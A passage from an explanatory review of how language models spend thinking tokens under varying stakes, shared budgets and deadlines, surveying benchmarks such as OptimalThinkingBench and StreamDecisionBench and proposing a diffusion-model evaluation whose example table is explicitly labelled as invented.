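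The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary between questions, the probability that β₃ is negative fell to 93.5%, just below the 95% the original plan required. The study included no dedicated reasoning models, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining when a question lacked necessary information, which is consistent with this result.

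### Higher stakes

In the broadest test so far, most models thought less when errors mattered more, the opposite of what the diffusion model would predict. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 21 models played a manager who assigns projects to a person or an AI system. For each project, the prompt stated how much more accurate one worker was, how much the person would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, and whether the stakes for the organization were low, medium or high.

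The researchers could count thinking tokens for ten of the models. Nine used fewer tokens on high-stakes projects than on low-stakes ones, and Gemini-4 used more. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers compared the same 315 projects at each stakes level and sampled 40 answers to each, so the differences are probably not due to chance.

A better explanation is that high stakes made the choice easier. Collins and colleagues estimated how many points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. For people, the figure was 2.96 at low stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. If the AI system is 10 points more accurate, but the person would enjoy the project 40 points more than their usual work, the accuracy is worth about 30 points of enjoyment at low stakes, so the person narrowly gets the project. The same accuracy is worth about 61 points at high stakes, so the AI system gets it.

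Most models changed their priorities much more than people did. At high stakes, one point of accuracy was worth more than 20 points of enjoyment for 11 of the 21 models. The 10-point difference in accuracy was then worth more than 200 points of enjoyment. Because the enjoyment scale ends at 100, the manager can simply pick the more accurate worker. All ten models also used more tokens when accuracy and enjoyment favoured different workers, which supports this explanation. In the diffusion model, the high stakes seem to have raised the drift rate.

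A higher threshold could also have been present but hidden by the easier choice. The task has no correct answer, so accuracy can't reveal it. The prompt's invitation to think "briefly" may also have limited any increase. A cleaner test would use questions with correct answers and vary only the harm an error would do.

#### The same question in people

Tsvilodub and colleagues came closer to such a test with people. They had 126 participants judge whether grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions were answerable, then give the answer or explain what was missing. Some questions were worth more points than others, and a high total earned a bonus of up to £0.20. The analysis included the 83 people who passed an attention check.

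People took about 13% longer on high-value questions than on questions with no stated value. They gave slightly better answers to high-value questions than to low-value ones, with a 96% probability that the difference is real. This is consistent with people using a higher threshold for high-value questions, but the evidence is weak because the increase in time could be as small as 1% and the recorded time includes typing the answer.

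The researchers also gave models a prompt saying that the task was "very important". With this prompt, the original small reasoning models wrote 160 more tokens on answerable questions and 293 more on unanswerable ones. But it also asked for detailed reasoning, while the usual prompt told the models to stop as soon as they noticed missing information. These instructions, rather than the stated importance, may explain the entire increase.

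Training affected how many tokens the new prompt added. In models trained with a plain length penalty, it added only about 100 tokens on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. In models trained with SURE, the researchers' more selective penalty, it added 134 on answerable questions and 354 on unanswerable ones. Training a model to be brief may therefore also make it less responsive when a user asks for more thought.

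### Sharing one budget between questions

A user may also give a model several tasks and a single limit on time or tokens. Thinking longer about one task then leaves less for the others. Consider an exam with a total budget of 6,000 thinking tokens:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 |
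| 4 | 3 | 3,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 12 | 3,000 | 4 |

A model that works through the questions in order solves questions 1 and 2, runs out of tokens and scores 14. One that splits the budget equally has 1,200 tokens for each question, solves only question 3 and scores 6. The best choice is to solve questions 2, 3 and 5, which uses the whole 6,000-token budget and scores 28.

Tokens used on one question aren't available for the others, so each token has to earn enough points to justify its use, much as it does under a length penalty in training. Here, a question is worth working on only if it earns at least about 4 points per 1,000 tokens. In a real exam, the model would have to estimate how many tokens each question needs and whether it can solve it. It would then have to start with the most promising questions and drop one when further work on it is likely to earn fewer points per token than starting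 another.

#### What the models did

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested seven models on exams of this kind: R1-7B, R1-14B, three Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-V4 models. They built 50 exams with 5 mathematics problems, 50 with 10 and 50 with 20. The prompt showed all the questions and their points, stated the total budget and asked the model to maximize its score. It didn't require a particular order. The software stopped the thinking when the budget ran out and then asked for the answers.

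Depending on the condition, every question was worth 10 points, the points were random, or harder questions were worth more or less than easier ones. The researchers also varied the order of the questions. To count the tokens spent on each one, they split the thinking wherever the model mentioned a question's label. The table shows average correlations across the seven models:

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
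|---|---|---|---|
| Later position and tokens spent | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty and tokens spent | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Point value and tokens spent | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Position and order of work | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |

The models mostly worked in the order given, used the most tokens on early questions and gave little weight to how many points each question was worth. Fan and colleagues interpret the falling correlation between token use and difficulty as a sign that models respond to difficulty only once they are working on a question. But running out of tokens would also lower the correlation, because a question the model never reaches gets no tokens however hard it is. Running out could also explain why position matters more in longer exams, without any change in strategy.

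The share of questions that received substantial work also fell. For the five R1 and Qwen3 models, it dropped from 80% in 5-question exams to 40% in 20-question exams. DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked on only 23% of the questions in the longest exams.

To find out whether the models chose the right questions, the researchers ran each question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They defined a question's value as its points divided by the tokens used, or zero if the model got it wrong. In ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions the models worked on overlapped 59% with the most valuable ones, the same as for a random choice, and 76% with the earliest ones. About a third of the thinking went to questions the model had also failed with the large budget. The models couldn't know these values in advance, but they could see the points.

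Working in order was most harmful when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. In that order, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easiest and most valuable questions came first. The other five models' scores mostly stayed the same.

Those five models did adapt somewhat to the points, at least when the valuable questions were also the easy ones. When the hard questions came first, all five followed the given order less closely if those questions were worth little than if they were worth a lot. For R1-14B, the correlation between a question's position and when the model worked on it fell from 0.82 to 0.34. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.25, so that model tended to start with the easy, valuable questions near the end.

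#### What planning prompts changed

The researchers also added hints to the prompt. One told the model to plan its spending, another said that it could skip questions, and a third said that it could recheck early answers if it had tokens left. The table shows the share of questions that received substantial work, averaged over the R1 and Qwen3 models:

| Hint | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
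|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Plan | 89% | 73% | 54% |
| May skip | 86% | 69% | 45% |
| May recheck | 79% | 57% | 37% |
| All three | 89% | 74% | 51% |

The planning hint spread the thinking over more questions but didn't direct it to the ones worth the most points. In the longest exams, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it fell from +0.16 to +0.08. As the worked exam shows, spreading tokens evenly can be worse than working in order if it leaves most questions unfinished.

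In practice, the best policy depended on the number of questions in the exam. The researchers compared the shared budget with separate prompts that each gave one question an equal share of the tokens. The shared budget scored 2.6 points higher with 5 questions, about the same with 10 and 5.0 points lower with 20. Separate prompts also keep the questions from interfering with one another, so the difference at 20 isn't due only to how the models divided their tokens.

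Two features of the exam may have made it harder to ration tokens. The prompt ended by telling the model to think through each question carefully, which favours working in order. The model also had to track its own token use, which models did badly in Wu and colleagues' search experiment. In a version with short programming questions, four models used the entire 3,000-token budget in at least 96% of the 20-question exams, and planning hardly changed how many questions they worked on.

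*Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) found that putting several questions in one prompt reduced thinking tokens, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. But the prompt also included an instruction to answer "cheaply and efficiently", and a longer input can shorten thinking even without such an instruction. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the models weighed one question against another.

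The exams give some evidence that the threshold can change. A solver should accept less certainty on each question when more are waiting, just as people do best with a lower threshold when the next trial comes sooner. The R1 and Qwen3 models worked on an average of 4.0 questions in the shortest exams and 8.1 in the longest. If they used most of the budget in both, they spent about half as many tokens on each question they attempted in the longest exams. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adjusted much less, working on 4.5 questions out of 10 and 4.7 out of 20.

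## How to test for overthinking and underthinking together

Testing only on easy questions favours a model that never thinks, while testing only on hard questions favours one that always thinks at length. On one set of easy questions, thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.3%, using an average of 1,632 thinking tokens. On a set of hard questions, it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5%.

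### Scoring easy and hard questions together

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues published these figures in *OptimalThinkingBench* (August 2025), a benchmark that gives a model one score for both kinds of question. Its easy half has 133 mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 fields (for example, how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod). Llama-4-Maverick wrote the general questions and their answers, and the researchers kept a question only if the same model then gave the same answer in all eight attempts.

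The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 types, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 competition mathematics problems. To find tasks that need thinking, the researchers kept only those where a very small model with thinking (Qwen3-1.7B) beat a very large one without it (Qwen3-235B) by more than ten percentage points. Because they chose the tasks this way, the benchmark can't show how often thinking matters more than model size.

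The hard half counts only accuracy. In the easy half, a correct answer that takes n thinking tokens earns

score = 1 − n/1,000, or 0 if n is 1,000 or more

and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct answer after 250 tokens earns 0.75, so every 100 tokens cost as much as ten points of accuracy. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two halves, 2EH/(E + H), which stays close to the lower one. Qwen2.5-72B, which doesn't think, scored 96.3% on the easy half and 10.5% on the hard half. The ordinary average would be 53%, but the harmonic mean is 19%.

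Some of the first results were:

| Model | Tokens, easy half | Score, easy half | Score, hard half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6% | 65.0% | 71.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 154 | 83.3% | 57.9% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 71.3% | 58.3% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not thinking | 0 | 97.4% | 32.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 0 | 96.7% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1,632 | 14.6% | 55.5% | 23.2% |

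Newer models have replaced most of these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also depend heavily on the 1,000-token limit. With a limit of 10,000, Qwen3-235B with thinking would score about 82% on the easy half and 66% overall, about twice its score without thinking. The choice of limit reflects how much the evaluator minds extra tokens, and no value is neutral.

The benchmark also showed that models respond to superficial features. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened thinking by about 42 tokens. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their tokens on the easy half by 23% without lowering accuracy. On the hard half, it reduced accuracy by 1.1 points.

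Aggarwal and colleagues then tried published methods for shortening thinking, in six combinations of method and model. Five of the six lowered accuracy on the hard half, by up to 13 points, which a test with only easy questions would not have shown. A separate program that switched thinking on or off for each question raised the Qwen3 models' average score from 24% to 47%. Switching thinking off for the whole easy half and on for the whole hard half would have raised it to 61%.

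Later work has reused the scoring. *Think Right* (2025), for example, uses it to evaluate a training method. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that combines accuracy and token efficiency for 53 models. The benchmark uses only basic mathematics, so it detects overthinking better than underthinking.

### When a late answer is worthless

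Users often care more about time than tokens, and sometimes an answer is useless after a deadline. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated an automated laboratory where a model reads noisy measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept it. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting either scores 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing the sample. If the answer is late, the software rejects the sample. The researchers could calculate the best decision exactly.

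The researchers first ignored time and measured how much value Claude Haiku 5.5 lost compared with the best decision. The average loss was 0.268 without thinking and 0.057 with thinking at low effort. Medium and high effort did not detectably reduce the loss further, but the share of answers that arrived within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high. With a 10-second deadline, high effort would therefore probably have been worse than low effort.

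In a second experiment, with 600 new decisions, thinking earned 0.123 more per decision than not thinking with a 60-second deadline, but only 0.005 more with a 2.1-second deadline. When the model thought, 54.5% of its answers met the shorter deadline, compared with 98.8% when it didn't.

It might seem enough to measure how good the answers are and how many arrive on time, then multiply the two. The researchers tested this on 1,200 more decisions. With thinking, 45% of answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, and the average answer was worth 0.161 more than rejecting the sample. Multiplying gives 0.073, but the answers that arrived on time earned only 0.023 per decision. The gap is

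overestimate = t(1 − t) × (value of late answers − value of on-time answers)

where t is the share on time. Late answers were worth 0.251 on average and on-time ones 0.051. Haiku tended to think longest where its answer was most valuable, so the deadline removed its best work. This calculation needs each answer's value and arrival time together.

A deadline can also reverse a ranking. In a comparison of four models with a 2.1-second deadline, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking earned the most, at 0.284 per decision. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking earned only 0.047, but 0.454 when late answers also counted. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, Opus on a faster, more expensive service earned the most, and standard Opus nearly matched it from 10 seconds. Some reversals are unreliable. At 2.1 seconds, Haiku did better without thinking in the 1,200 decisions, but worse without it in a repeat with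 300 decisions.

A person facing a deadline should lower the threshold, but Haiku and Opus showed no clear sign of doing the equivalent. When the prompt stated the real deadline instead of 60 seconds, the value they delivered changed by at most 0.02, though given the uncertainty, the true change could be as large as about 0.05.

Token counts are a poor substitute for measured time because speed also depends on how busy the server is. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests to one Qwen3-8B server from 8 to 56, the average answer in thinking mode grew only from 1,359 to 1,430 tokens, but the share that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

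### Decisions that go out of date

Some software keeps acting on a model's last answer until a new one arrives. For example, if a customer starts to read out card details, a call recorder keeps running until it receives the model's instruction to pause. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) therefore measures the share of time that the decision the software is acting on is correct, including while the model is still thinking about the next one. It simulates eight situations with 60 updates each, and calculates scores for updates between 0.5 and 8 seconds apart.

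Suppose a model is always right but takes L seconds to answer. If the situation lasts H seconds and divides into K periods, each with its own correct decision, the score is

score = 1 − KL/H

as long as every period is longer than L. With 20 periods in 120 seconds and a delay of 2 seconds, a model that never makes a mistake scores 67%.

The table shows how the order of three models depends on the pace. The average gives each doubling of the interval equal weight:

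| Model | Accuracy ignoring time | Average, 0.5–8 seconds | Updates every 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (a commercial model for fast decisions) | 62.4% | 58.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, no thinking | 81.9% | 55.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 99.9% | 49.5% | 87.5% |

Astra was almost never wrong about the information it received, but its decision was out of date 47% of the time. Jev usually answered within a quarter of a second and lost most of its score to wrong answers.

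Switching thinking off helped one model and hurt another. Without it, GPT-5.6-terra answered 0.77 seconds sooner and its average score rose from 52.1% to 55.5%. GPT-5.6-luna answered 1.13 seconds sooner, but its lower accuracy brought its score down from 45.5% to 30.9%. The best result, 69.5%, came from combining recorded answers so that a fast model answered first and Astra corrected it.

### Modelling accuracy and length together

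Another approach is to fit a statistical model to accuracy and thinking length at once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted a method for analysing how accurately and quickly students answer test questions:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + b)

log(thinking tokens) = ω − φτ + random variation

Each language model has an ability θ and a speed τ. Each question has an easiness b and a usual thinking length ω. The parameters a and φ set how strongly ability and speed, respectively, matter for that question. The function Φ converts any number into a probability, and ρ is the correlation between ability and speed across models.

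The researchers fitted this to 138 combinations of model and prompt on four mathematics tests. The correlation was strongly negative on each test, meaning that more capable models tended to think longer. Including length also cut the average error in predicting answers to new questions from 0.269 to 0.183.

But the method treats long thinking as a sign of ability. On AIME 2025, one version of Qwen3-30B solved 15 problems with an average of 5,168 tokens, and another solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The method ranked the second version higher, whereas *OptimalThinkingBench* would penalize extra tokens on easy questions. The method is meant to measure ability, so its rankings don't show which model uses tokens well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models think at length and still fail, which a single correlation for all models can't capture. Zhai and colleagues found such differences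 between models on MATH-500.

The method also assumes that accuracy and length are unrelated for a given model and question, so it can't represent a model that fails more often when it thinks longer about the same question. It also has no threshold that could show how cautious a model is.

A diffusion model has both features, but apparently no published study has fitted one to a language model's answers and token counts. In the nearest work, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* fits a drift-diffusion process to sentence-to-sentence changes in a model's activations. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that token counts from repeated attempts at a problem closely follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, though one language model's counts had two peaks. A diffusion model also predicts a long tail, but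 many other processes produce one too, and the diffusion model's distinctive prediction is how length and accuracy change together.

### A worked evaluation

An evaluator can test that prediction by changing one thing at a time on the same questions. Suppose there are 200 yes-or-no questions about whether a delivery plan will work, each with an easier and a harder version of equal length. Two possible answers are needed because the basic diffusion model has two thresholds. The standard condition uses the easier version, and each other condition makes one change:

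- **Difficulty:** the harder version of the question.
- **Stakes:** a mistake would leave a hospital without medicine instead of delaying a parcel. The correct answer stays the same.
- **Deadline:** the prompt asks for an answer within 10 seconds instead of 60.
- **Instruction:** the prompt asks for careful work. The standard prompt has a neutral sentence of the same length.

Official difficulty ratings may not be good enough for choosing the questions. Gjølbye and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from how often 32 models solved each problem, and their estimates correlated with existing measures at only 0.42 to 0.56. The evaluator should also alternate between conditions while collecting answers. Barazandeh and colleagues collected their medium-effort answers 13 hours after the low-effort ones, so they couldn't rule out that the provider's service had changed in between.

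With the noise set to 1, the formulas for the diffusion model can be turned around to give the drift rate v and the threshold a:

a/v = T/(2p − 1)

a × v = ½ ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the accuracy and T is the average number of thinking tokens in thousands, minus a fixed amount for steps such as restating the question. The table assumes 200 tokens for this. **All of its results are invented**, with five answers to each question in each condition:

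| Condition | Accuracy | Thinking tokens | Tool calls | Rechecks | Drift rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88% | 960 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harder | 73% | 1,120 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| High stakes | 93% | 1,400 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 1.34 |
| 10-second deadline | 80% | 560 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| "Work carefully" | 88% | 1,900 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.67 | 1.49 |

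This imaginary model thinks longer on harder questions without being more cautious, because only the drift rate changes. High stakes raise the threshold, and the deadline lowers it. If high stakes had instead produced 93% accuracy with 700 tokens, the drift rate would have been 1.49 and the threshold 0.87, which would mean the model was thinking more effectively rather than more cautiously.

Telling the model to work carefully doubles the tokens it uses and adds three rechecks, but doesn't improve accuracy. The formulas can reproduce this only with both a higher threshold and a lower drift rate. A simpler explanation is that the extra rechecks confirm the answer the model already has, which is overthinking whatever the penalty per token.

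The same data can also point to underthinking. With a drift rate of 0.5, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 should increase accuracy on the harder questions from 73% to 88% and add about 2,100 tokens. If the evaluator has decided in advance that a percentage point of accuracy is worth more than about 140 tokens, the model thinks too little on these questions. These figures are predictions, so the evaluator should test them by giving the model a larger budget on a random half of its attempts.

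An evaluator can find the questions where more thinking helps by forcing the model to answer at different points in a run and comparing the answers. The model's confidence is a poor guide to which questions these are. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) found in *ThinkJev* that thinking often did not correct the decisions where Qwen3.5-27B was least sure of its direct answer.

Several details can spoil the comparison:

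- **Accuracy near 100%.** The formulas then give unreliable thresholds. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was almost always right at low, medium and high effort, so its accuracy couldn't show what the extra effort was for.
- **Tool calls.** One call can settle a question with few thinking tokens, which looks like a higher drift rate. The evaluator should repeat the test without tools.
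- **Late answers.** The software should let the model finish and apply the deadline to the recorded arrival times afterwards. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether the model adjusted to the deadline or the software cut it off.
- **Questions of mixed difficulty.** A mixture of easy and hard questions can look like a falling threshold, so the evaluator should compare fast and slow answers to the same question.
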